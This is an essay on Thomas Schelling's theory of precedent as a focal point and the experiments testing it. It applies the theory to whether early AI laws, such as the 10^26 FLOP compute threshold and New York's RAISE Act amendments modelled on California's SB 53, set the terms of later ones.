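# Precedent as a focal point: Schelling's argument and early AI laws, declarations and pledges

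## Why did Schelling think a past settlement shapes the next one?

A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining, threats and limited war. He used it to explain why negotiators often settle where earlier negotiators did, even when nothing obliges them to. A precedent is an earlier settlement, law or declaration that later bargainers can see, whether or not it binds them. Schelling thought a precedent could sometimes shape the next settlement just by being visible.

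Some writers and officials now similarly claim that the first AI laws, summit declarations and company pledges have become the baseline for later ones. Few of them cite Schelling, but his argument is the natural one to test their claim against, because it does not require the earlier text to have legal force.

### Meeting without talking

Schelling began with people who want the same thing and cannot communicate. In one of his puzzles, two strangers must meet in New York City on a given day. Nobody has told them where or when, and they have no earlier understanding about it. Guessing where the other would like to go doesn't help, because each will go wherever he thinks the other expects him to go. Yet more than half of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

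Logic alone does not produce that answer. Schelling suspected that people chose the station because he had asked in New Haven, Connecticut, and that respondents from elsewhere might have chosen a different meeting place. A focal point must stand out, and it must be the only thing that stands out in that way. Schelling also used maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. He listed precedent among the clues that can help people coordinate, along with analogy, symmetry and accidents of arrangement.

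*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 theory of convention to these games. Lewis treats a convention as an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view.

Schelling then added a conflict of interest to the puzzle. Two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails without talking. A match on heads is worth $3 to A and $2 to B, and a match on tails reverses those amounts. A mismatch pays neither player anything. This is an example of tacit bargaining, in which the parties cannot or do not communicate fully. Of the 22 people who played as A, 16 chose heads. So did 15 of the 22 who played as B, even though matching on heads paid them less than matching on tails.

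Schelling remarked that together the players did substantially better than chance, but almost all of the gain went to the A's. If every A meets a randomly chosen B, the pairs match 58% of the time, against 50% for players who toss coins. An A then expects about $1.66 and a B about $1.25, which is what a B would expect from coin-tossing. Following a focal point can still be the best choice for the side it disadvantages. Given what the A's did, a B who chose heads could expect $1.45, and a B who chose tails only 82 cents.

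These were small and, in Schelling's own word, "unscientific" samples, and later experimenters have put the idea to stricter tests.

### Bargaining aloud

Schelling argued that hints of this kind keep much of their force even in explicit bargaining, where the parties can talk and make offers and so seem not to need them. Two people who can phone each other, for example, can agree on a meeting place without both having to guess Grand Central.

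In most negotiations, both sides would prefer any of a range of deals to no deal. For any deal in that range, at least one side, and probably both, would have conceded more rather than lose the agreement, and very often the other side knows it. Somebody could therefore have done better by insisting. But whether it is wise to insist depends on whether the other side will give way, and the other side is making the same calculation. The talks can only end at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. The merits of the deals do not single out such a point, since in every deal at least one side would have conceded more. Schelling proposed that an outcome can become that point by being conspicuous, whether for its simplicity, its uniqueness or its history.

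A conspicuous outcome also gives a side that is making concessions a place to stop. A negotiator who drops his demand from 60% to 50% can hold firm there. If he drops to 49%, the other side will expect more concessions and wait for them. For the same reason, a small concession can be harder to make than a large one. The negotiator's only argument for stopping at a conspicuous outcome may be the question "If not here, where?", which can be enough when nobody has a good answer.

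Schelling had thinner evidence for this step than for the puzzles, because he had run no experiments in which people bargained aloud. He relied on real bargains that ended in suspiciously simple outcomes. Negotiators split the difference. A car salesman who quotes a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is practically inviting the customer to knock off the $7.63. After many proposals for sharing the costs of UNRRA, the Allies' Second World War relief agency, governments settled on a flat 1% of gross national product, which was also what the United States wanted. Schelling conceded that the focal point may change once people can speak. He also conceded that neither the puzzles nor the anecdotes would persuade on their own, so he based his argument on both.

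Schelling wrote that the influence of precedent "greatly exceeds its logical importance or legal force". Once a union and an employer have settled a strike, or states have settled a debt between them, later negotiators often copy the terms "almost by default", adopting them unless someone makes a successful case for others. He granted that there is sometimes a good reason for uniformity, and that similar circumstances sometimes produce similar deals. But more often, he thought, the parties have no will to fight for different terms when there is a dramatic precedent.

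He gave no count to support "more often". His one concrete example, in a footnote, is that several Middle Eastern oil-royalty arrangements converged quickly on a 50-50 split a few years after the Second World War. An even split is the most conspicuous division, so two parties who had never heard of a neighbour's contract might well have chosen it. The speed of the convergence suggests that the later bargainers were looking at the earlier deals, but the example can't separate the effect of precedent from the appeal of equal shares.

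If conspicuous outcomes decide bargains, a skilful negotiator can do much to shape the result before the talks open. Schelling imagined a committee that has to divide some costs. Its members are already constrained by whether their terms of reference use the word "dues" or "taxes", by whether the staff have brought figures for national income or for the balance of payments, and by who is in the room, since people who took part in an earlier negotiation bring its precedents with them. A focal point can therefore give one side bargaining power as well as reflect the power that side already had.

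One of Schelling's puzzles supports this. Two people with incomes of $150 and $100 had to propose, without talking, how to split a $25 tax bill. Five of the six richer players and seven of the ten poorer ones proposed shares in proportion to income, $15 and $10. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other details to the question, most players on both sides proposed an even split. A party that dislikes the obvious precedent can likewise try to make it less prominent by raising other considerations.

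A precedent can also work as a pledge by one side, and this use does not depend on shared expectations. A government that has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force can base a present demand on that principle. If it gives way, it loses the principle along with the demand. Its opponent can see this and has more reason to believe that the government will hold out.

### Practice bargains

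Early agreements can also make later ones possible without supplying any of their terms. Suppose two parties agree that each will send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and because both know this, neither wants to pay first. Schelling proposed splitting the sum into small instalments, so that each party risks only one at a time. Each can also see that the other would lose future instalments by cheating.

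When a big issue can't be divided, Schelling advised settling some minor ones first, for practice. These preparatory bargains create what he called "a tradition of trust". They also protect whoever opens the next round, because a proposal that might look too eager out of the blue looks businesslike after a record of successful deals. He worried that East and West might run out of small disputes. If only the ultimate issue remained, a final disposition of all territories and armaments, both sides might be afraid to start negotiating.

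Here the first deal gives the parties evidence of good faith that they carry into the second, though the terms of the two deals may be unrelated. So when a later agreement follows an earlier one, it matters whether the parties copied its content or had only learned that they could deal with each other.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

Schelling had a rule for telling which precedents hold better than others. He was thinking about enemies who want to keep a war limited but can hardly negotiate while fighting it. He argued that any limit they reach tacitly has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

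Schelling's model was poison gas, which the main powers of the Second World War did not use against one another. "No gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where, against whom and with what warning. Each side could only have guessed at the other's answers. He applied the same reasoning to atomic weapons in the Korean War. Both sides could recognise a ban on all of them without discussion, but a tacit limit on their size would have needed a number, and no number was more obvious than those near it. Apart from round figures, few points on a numerical scale stand out, so a limit of degree, such as an AI rule that applies from a set amount of training computation, has to rely on a round figure.

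By the late 1950s engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for some strategists to regard them as just another form of artillery. In an appendix to the book, Schelling accepted the technical facts but argued that nuclear weapons were still different because there was a tradition that they were different. Everyone shared an expectation that governments might not use them, even though governments kept declaring themselves ready to. He proposed a test in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that simple limits such as "none" would be matched by other people's answers, while intricate limits would have few matches or none. He did not claim that the test would prove which limits hold in war.

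Schelling warned that the first use of a nuclear weapon in a limited war might destroy the main inhibition against using them in the next one, so the precedent could matter more than the battle. He also warned that governments could strengthen or weaken the tradition of not using nuclear weapons in peacetime. An agreement to suspend nuclear tests would probably strengthen it, while using nuclear explosives to move earth on construction sites might gradually weaken it.

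Schelling returned to the subject in his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, with four and a half more decades of evidence. He recalled that in 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons as being as available for use as any other munitions. These declarations did not dispel the taboo against using them. In 1964 President Johnson said, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another." Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years, treating the record of non-use as an investment that using the weapons would destroy. The Soviet Union later fought a long and humiliating war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

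Precedent is hard to separate from other motives for not using nuclear weapons. Schelling pointed out that fear of retaliation also restrained the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, so the best evidence for the tradition comes from cases in which a nuclear power faced an opponent without such weapons. Even among these, the first case, Korea, is doubtful. Schelling said there may have been more than enough other reasons for American restraint there, and he could not recall the government worrying much about the precedent it would set. The tradition seems to have begun before anyone was trying to create one. He also said we do not know whether it could have recovered after being broken.

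The heads-or-tails game is also an imperfect analogy. A player who picks tails when the other picks heads loses at once, but a state that used a nuclear weapon against a weaker enemy might have gained at first. The harm would have come later, in wars fought without the old limit.

### How much belief a precedent needs

The heads-or-tails payoffs can serve as a small model of precedent between two states, each of which adopts standard A or standard B. If both adopt A, the first state gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both adopt B, the payoffs are reversed. If they adopt different standards, both get 0.

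In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson restates focal points in terms of Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria here. In a third equilibrium, each state randomises, choosing its preferred standard with probability 0.6, which leaves the other state indifferent between its two options. They then match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2. Both would do better with either match, since a state gets 2 even from matching on the standard it likes less. Schelling did a similar calculation for another game in an appendix, with a similar result.

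Myerson writes that anything in the history of the game that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead the players to expect it and so make it rational to play. But the game theorist John Harsanyi wanted rational behaviour to depend on payoffs alone, and with Reinhard Selten he worked out a rule for picking one equilibrium in every game. The two-state game stays the same if the states are swapped and the standards renamed, so a rule that looks only at payoffs must treat the two states alike. The only equilibrium that does so is the randomised one, worth 1.2 to each state. Schelling thought sensible players ought to use whatever clues they can both see. He seems right about this game, where ignoring history leaves both players worse off.

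Now suppose the two states have an earlier agreement on A and the payoffs are unchanged. The second state, which would prefer B, believes the first will follow that precedent with probability r. It expects 2r from adopting A and 3(1 − r) from adopting B, so A is at least as good for it when r is 0.6 or more. In Schelling's sample, 73% of the players labelled A chose heads, well above that threshold.

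The reasoning works for other payoffs. Let a be what a state gets if both follow the precedent, b what it gets if both choose the alternative, and d what it gets from a mismatch, with d below both a and b. Following the precedent is worth ra + (1 − r)d, and choosing the alternative is worth rd + (1 − r)b. The first is at least as large as the second when

r ≥ (b − d)/(a + b − 2d).

The argument depends on d being lower than a and b. If a state did better by departing from the precedent even while the other kept to it, matching on the precedent would not be an equilibrium, and the state would depart however much attention both paid to the precedent. Myerson similarly argues that people will desert a reformer's plan if it is not an equilibrium, even when a leader urges them to follow it. History can also focus attention on a bad equilibrium. In one of Myerson's games, two friendly players get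 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If a friendly player meets an aggressive one, the friendly player gets nothing and the aggressive player gets 40. After a history of aggression, neither player should try being friendly until they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

In the two-state game, the strength of the precedent depends mostly on d, the value of a mismatch. With a = 2 and b = 3, if a mismatch is worth nothing, the second state should follow the precedent only if it believes there is at least a 0.6 probability that the first state will too. If a mismatch is worth 1, perhaps because each state can manage tolerably well with its own standard, the required probability rises to 2/3. At 1.5 it is 3/4, which is more confidence than the choices of Schelling's A players would have justified. As d approaches 2, the second state's payoff at the precedent,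 the required probability approaches 1, so a precedent has little influence on a state that is content with no agreement.

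## Do precedents and laws steer choices in experiments?

The more strongly each side believes that the other will follow a precedent, the more the precedent influences their bargain. Payoffs alone do not determine that belief, so experimenters have created precedents in the laboratory and recorded whether people followed them.

### Precedents made to order

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) had groups repeatedly play a game in which each player's earnings depended on their own choice and the group's median choice. A group could settle on any of several choices, some more profitable for everyone than others. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009) reports that the first round's median persisted through the remaining rounds every time. Van Huyck and colleagues attributed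 this to "the historical accident of the initial median".

The economist Al-Ubaydli doubted that a group's first-round choice was an accident. Cautious people may pick a safe, low-paying option in both the first round and the last because of their caution, not because of precedent. To separate the two explanations, he set the precedent at random. In his game, seven players each choose 0 or 1. Choosing 0 always pays $3. Choosing 1 pays $5 if the median choice is 1 and $1 if it is 0, so a player who doesn't mind risk should choose 1 when the chance of a median of 1 is better than even. In some sessions, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly selected choice, which fixed the median for two rounds. The three people knew this, and then played a third round without the computers.

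All nine groups with a precedent median of 1 repeated it, but only three of the ten groups with a precedent median of 0 did. The precedent changed the chance of the better outcome by 30 percentage points, though the evidence for this effect is weak because there were so few groups (p = 0.08). When all seven players were human, each of the twelve groups repeated its precedent, a difference of 100 percentage points. Al-Ubaydli concludes that naturally arising precedents can make the effect look more than three times as large as it is. Players' caution seems to explain part of this overstatement, since those who opened with the safe choice also took fewer risks in a separate lottery task.

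But his comparison may err in the other direction. In the all-human groups, the old median was evidence of how the remaining players behaved, whereas the three people could learn nothing about one another from the computers' choices. A precedent may hold better when the same parties set it than when they inherit it from strangers.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested whether a precedent lasts when people can drift away from it in small steps. Two players each demanded some lottery tickets without seeing the other's demand. If the demands were compatible, both players got what they asked for, and otherwise neither got anything. Each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. The first player could get up to about 10 tickets and the second up to 5, and this lopsidedness gave four theories of bargaining four different answers:

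- 4.1 tickets each, the equal division;
- 6.8 and 3.4, in proportion to the most that each could have got;
- 8.4 and 2.9, the solution of the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two shares;
- 9.9 and 2.1, which maximises their sum.

The 252 subjects first played ten practice games against robots, which drifted towards one of these four divisions. The subjects then played 40 games against one another, changing partners and roles. At first, groups played close to where the robots had led them, but those that started from the equal division or the largest total moved well away. Groups that started from the proportional division moved only a little, and those that started from Nash's solution stayed there.

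The abandoned divisions, in which the first player demanded 4.1 or 9.9 tickets, were not equilibria. In the game as the computers ran it, an equilibrium required the first player to demand between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets. Early in the real games, someone could typically gain about half a ticket by departing from the group's usual demand. By the end, the typical gain was worth a third of a penny. This agrees with Myerson's point that people will desert a plan that is not an equilibrium.

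Within the range, the division players had practised still affected their demands. In most sessions, the screen showed players the expected earnings from each demand. Among those groups, the first player's median demand ended between 6.35 and 7.2 after practice on the equal division, and between 8.0 and 8.55 after practice on Nash's solution. Five more groups practised on the equal division but played without that aid, and on average they moved further away from an equal split. Demands had stopped moving by the last ten games, so more play would probably not have made the groups converge. The experiment therefore supports a limited version of Schelling's claim, in which a precedent can select among stable outcomes but can't sustain an unstable one.

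Afterwards Binmore and colleagues asked the subjects what division would be fair. Each group's median answer closely matched what that group had just been doing, so people who defend a precedent as fair may have come to think it fair because they are used to it. In their survey *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), Isoni, Sugden and Zheng cite this experiment and Roth and Schoumaker's *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982) as evidence that leading people to one equilibrium can have persistent effects. They add that precedents may also affect people's judgements of what is right, which makes it hard to attribute the result to coordination alone.

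### Law as a focal point

A law can also single out one outcome. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argues that this gives a law some influence even without penalties. If a government announces "drive on the right", drivers who want to avoid a crash will expect one another to keep right, and will do so themselves. McAdams extends the argument to disputes between parties who want different things, using an example from Schelling in which a traffic light fails and a bystander starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but a driver waved to a stop has reason to expect the other driver to go, and would rather stop than collide.

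McAdams does not claim that this effect matters more than penalties do. The effect also requires that the parties share an outcome they want to avoid, that the law be public and clear, and that no rival focal point be stronger. An old custom can be such a rival, in which case precedent works against the new law.

McAdams and Nadler (2003) tested the idea with a game called Hawk/Dove in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2005. Each player either insists (Hawk) or yields (Dove). If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets $2 and the one who yields gets nothing. If both yield, each gets $1, and if both insist, each loses $1. If both choose at random with equal odds, each can expect 50 cents. If both obey a public coin toss that tells one to insist and the other to yield, each can expect $1 before the toss, but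 the player told to yield ends up with nothing.

The subjects, 95 undergraduates, played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous partner. In some sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round to recommend which player should insist and which should yield. In others, a fellow student wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose this "leader" at random in some sessions and by a quiz on a recent election in others. They secretly gave the leaders the same random sequence of messages that the spinner had produced, and told the players they could ignore the recommendations.

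Without a message, 51% of players' choices matched what a message would have recommended. The figure was 65% with the spinner, 74% with the randomly chosen leader, and 76% with the quiz winner. McAdams and Nadler found no significant difference in the message's effect between players advised to insist and players advised to yield. So a message that everyone knew to be random could persuade people to accept the worse side of a bargain. The quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner, but not detectably more than the random leader.

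Each condition had only two sessions, and players in a session kept meeting one another, so the habits of one or two groups could account for some of these differences. The messages were instructions for the round about to begin, whereas a precedent usually comes from someone else's dispute, and the parties must first agree that it applies to theirs.

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) tested actual legal rules in hypothetical disputes. The 361 participants imagined that they and a stranger both had an honest claim to the same cat. If both insisted, a third party would give the cat away and it might be put down. Some participants also learned that an old court case favoured the stranger, but that suing would cost too much and the police and courts would do nothing. Knowing the law reduced the share who insisted from 44% to 27%. In another version, participants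 were better off insisting whatever the stranger did, so there was nothing to coordinate. There the law made almost no difference, with 66% insisting without it and 64% with it. If people had simply respected the law, it should have affected their choices in both versions. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The second test did produce a significant difference. Ninety-two law students imagined a contract negotiation in which only the remedy for breach remained open. The law supplied a default remedy, but the parties could write in whichever one they liked. When the students preferred any contract to none, a default that favoured the other side cut the share who insisted on their own remedy from 72% to 42%. When they preferred no contract to the other side's remedy, the share fell only from 90% to 78%.

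In the cat dispute, the participants who said they had chosen what was deserved almost entirely ignored the law. A focal point may therefore have little effect on a dispute that the parties see as a matter of right.

### When interests conflict

In Schelling's heads-or-tails game, most players followed the cue even when it favoured the other side, but later experimenters often failed to get the same result. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich in which pairs had to choose the same label, X or Y. When either match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. When the experimenters added ten cents to one player's payoff for each match, so that one player did slightly better on X and the other on Y, the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. The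 rate was 46% when the favoured player got $6 and 47% when that player got $10.

This result depends partly on how people see the task. In a 2013 experiment by Isoni and co-authors, players claimed discs on a board, and each disc lay nearer to one player than to the other. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. With discs worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of the players claimed the nearer one. Pairs could expect to collect 65% of the money available, against 49% when the layout gave no clue. With discs worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37% and 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. A focal point can thus help people coordinate when their interests conflict moderately, but a severe conflict can remove that benefit.

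Going first may be a stronger cue than a label. The same survey describes a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached one particular player's favourite outcome 19% of the time when both players chose at the same time, and 62% of the time when that player chose first, even though the second player couldn't see the choice.

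Schelling expected such cues to keep much of their influence once people could talk. In a 2014 version of the disc game, players had 90 seconds to make claims and respond to each other's. They tried first to take all the money available and then to divide it as equally as they could. The position of the discs affected who got the larger share only when several deals were equally good on both counts. This suggests that focal points in open bargaining mainly break ties, a smaller role than Schelling claimed for them.

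### A reason to repeat the past

Precedent also faces a philosophical objection. Suppose two friends managed to meet yesterday at St Pancras station in London, when they could have gone to Marylebone, and want to meet again today. They will succeed if both return to St Pancras or if both go to Marylebone. Knowing that the other is rational gives neither of them a reason to prefer St Pancras.

Janssen, who had raised this objection together with Sanjeev Goyal, compares it in *Focal Points* (1997) to an argument the philosopher Margaret Gilbert made in 1989. Another philosopher, David Gauthier, had held that rational people would go to the station that stands out. If meeting is worth 5, two people who both seek out that station get 5, while picking at random gets them 2.5 on average. Gilbert answered that Gauthier had left out a third plan, going to the station that does not stand out, which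 also gives them 5 if both follow it.

The objection is weaker when there are more than two options. If the friends had three stations to choose from, going back to the same one would be the only plan sure to bring them together, because switching would leave two possible stations. Most negotiators have far more than two possible terms, so this applies to many of the cases where precedent is supposed to matter.

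Another reply is to drop the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly. In the models that Janssen reviews, players look at a sample of recent play, expect more of the same, and gradually adopt whatever does best against it. Once one solution is more common than the others, more players adopt it, and it can last a long time before a run of chance deviations replaces it. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, explains such laboratory results by this kind of adaptation, because the usual refinements of rational play do not explain them.

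Gilbert's argument shows that rationality alone doesn't lead people to expect that others will follow a precedent. But someone who already expects this, from experience or custom, has good reason to follow the precedent too. A claim that a precedent shaped an agreement therefore needs evidence that the parties expected one another to follow it.

### From volunteers to governments

McAdams and Nadler think their theory applies to states. Two governments in a trade dispute may both regard a trade war as the worst outcome, and a court ruling can then help them avoid one even if nobody can enforce it. They cite a 2004 study by Tom Ginsburg and McAdams, which found that states were most likely to comply with the International Court of Justice when their dispute required coordination.

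But the laboratory games leave out much of what governments do. In most of them, each side chooses once, at the same time as the other, and earns nothing if the choices don't match. Governments can delay, add exceptions, trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, or keep their own rules and accept the difference. They can also argue about which of several precedents applies, and Isoni and colleagues found little research on competing cues.

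Governments also know less about each other than players in experiments do. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that players in the Van Huyck experiments were uncertain only about one another's choices. Negotiators may also not know what the other side wants or how badly. When Isoni and co-authors hid some of the payoffs in the disc game, players followed the focal cue less often. But pairs of people deciding together followed such cues more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging for delegations and committees.

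### Four signs of a focal precedent

Nobody can rerun a treaty negotiation without the precedent, but the experiments suggest what to look for in the record. Four signs together would make a good case that a precedent acted as a focal point, though any one of them could have another cause.

1. Other terms would have served as well. If the earlier term was plainly the best available, later negotiators could have chosen it on its merits. The case is stronger for an arbitrary number or definition, where the parties needed some common answer and several would have done.

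2. Parties who preferred another term accepted it. McAdams and Nadler's law students gave up the remedy they wanted because they expected the other side to hold to the default. A government's earlier drafts or public statements can show whether it made a similar concession. If every party wanted the term from the start, there was no conflict for the precedent to settle.

3. The term outlived the legal force of its source. Negotiators may copy a law that is in force because they have to comply with it anyway. If they keep using its terms after a government has repealed it, or if it never bound them, fear of penalties can't be the reason.

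4. Shared drafters, market pressure or savings from copying do not explain the reuse. Al-Ubaydli's cautious players could have produced the same outcome twice without any help from precedent, and the same officials or advisers can likewise write similar texts twice. Companies may press for uniform rules so that they can sell one product everywhere, and a small ministry may borrow wording to save time. In each of these cases the texts would match even if no party had expected the others to look to the earlier one.

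## Have early AI laws set the terms of later ones?

Two American cases are documented well enough to check for these signs. In one, lawmakers kept using a number from a presidential order after the next president had revoked the order. In the other, New York rewrote its AI law to match California's.

### A number that outlived its order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training. A limit of this kind is called a compute threshold.

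The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The figure of 10²⁶ applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then the number had also appeared in state bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces the threshold in most state bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) back to Biden's order. California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which kept 10²⁶ but replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. New York's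 Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a pending Massachusetts bill also use 10²⁶.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) that the Korean science ministry's notice for the decree sets the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10²⁶ FLOP. The stated reasons for this threshold included regulatory trends abroad, with the American 10²⁶ standard as the example. But in Korea the threshold is only one of several criteria, all of which a model must meet before the safety duties apply, according to *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen.

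The 10²⁶ threshold has also reappeared in federal proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that uses it to define a frontier model. Obernolte's follow-up bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Biden's threshold. CSIS reports that Biden's figure became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on that chapter at about the same time. Schelling expected limits of degree to settle on round figures, but 10²⁵ is as round as 10²⁶. The American precedent may have encouraged the EU to count training computation, but it didn't determine the threshold. In May 2026 the research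 group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen more that passed only the EU's threshold.

### What a fixed number misses

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that the models trained with the most computation are the most dangerous. Better methods can give a smaller model the same abilities, and the rule then doesn't cover it. CSIS adds that the threshold can also prove too low, if models just above it operate for months without serious incidents.

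New York's legislators faced this problem early. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and concern about it probably led them to cover models made by distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The clause would still have missed small, powerful models made in other ways, and the legislators later deleted it. Newsom had raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists compute thresholds among the Korean act's "blunt obligations".

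Lawmakers have tried to fix the problems with compute thresholds in different ways. The EU's AI Office can designate individual models below 10²⁵ for the top tier. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the American threshold but never lower it, which could exempt large models that turn out to be harmless but would not bring in dangerous small ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses classified benchmarking of a model's abilities to determine whether its voluntary testing scheme covers the model. If other governments follow, a better measure could replace 10²⁶.

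The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may have served as a focal point. Lawmakers could have chosen the EU's figure, or a test based on what a developer spent on computing instead of FLOP, like the one in Michigan's HB 4668. They also kept using 10²⁶ after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had never bound state legislatures or the Korean government.

Examples of anyone who wanted a different number and gave way are harder to find. Newsom comes closest, since he criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and then signed SB 53, which does the same. But SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements on developers, so he may have cared less about whom it covered. Also, state senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills and may simply have reused his own definition. Korea is better evidence, because its officials were writing for another country and had the American figure in mind. But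 even they may have used it only to avoid working out their own.

### New York rewrites its law

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The table draws on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause chart from the Future of Privacy Forum.

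| | RAISE, original | RAISE, amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or distilled from such a model | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Same as amended RAISE |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in all | Annual revenue over $500 million | Same as amended RAISE |
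| Harm that counts | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as amended RAISE |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for each violation |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
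| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Much of the amended RAISE Act's wording comes from California's SB 53. New York's "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework", California's term for the document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. Gluck found that developers must describe how they "approach" a list of topics under SB 53 and how they "handle" the same topics under the amended RAISE Act.

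New York kept or added several terms of its own besides the shorter deadline and the higher penalty for repeat violations:

- Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without one.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting duties. California gave its agency no similar power.
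- The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts university research.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", arguing that the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards the final version of SB 53 once it had set a benchmark. This resembles Schelling's remark that later negotiators copy earlier terms almost by default, though CSIS does not mention him and the connection is an inference.

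The rewrite fits Schelling's account better than the compute threshold does in one respect, because New York's legislators had already passed terms they preferred and then gave them up. But the industry disliked most of what they gave up, and could have pushed for lighter duties whether or not California had a law. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audit requirement, for example. The change in the definition of harm is stronger evidence for Schelling's account. Lowering the number from 100 people to 50 makes the law slightly broader, and a company is unlikely to have asked for that except to have the same definition in both states. The figures of 50 people and $500 million are also arbitrary enough that other figures would have worked.

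The loss of the whistleblower section is evidence against this. California has one, so legislators who only wanted to match California would have kept it.

SB 53 already applied to most of the companies that RAISE would regulate. It didn't bind New York's legislature, but those companies had an interest in a single set of rules. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the amendment could ease compliance across several states.

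In the two-state game, precedent had the most influence when both states gained little if their choices differed. New York, however, could have enforced its original law alongside California's, and developers would have borne most of the cost of complying with both. The case therefore looks more like companies seeking uniform rules than two governments trying to coordinate. The states may still have had one reason of their own to coordinate. The White House was urging Congress to override a "patchwork" of state laws, and two large states with nearly the same law were a weaker example of one.

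### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

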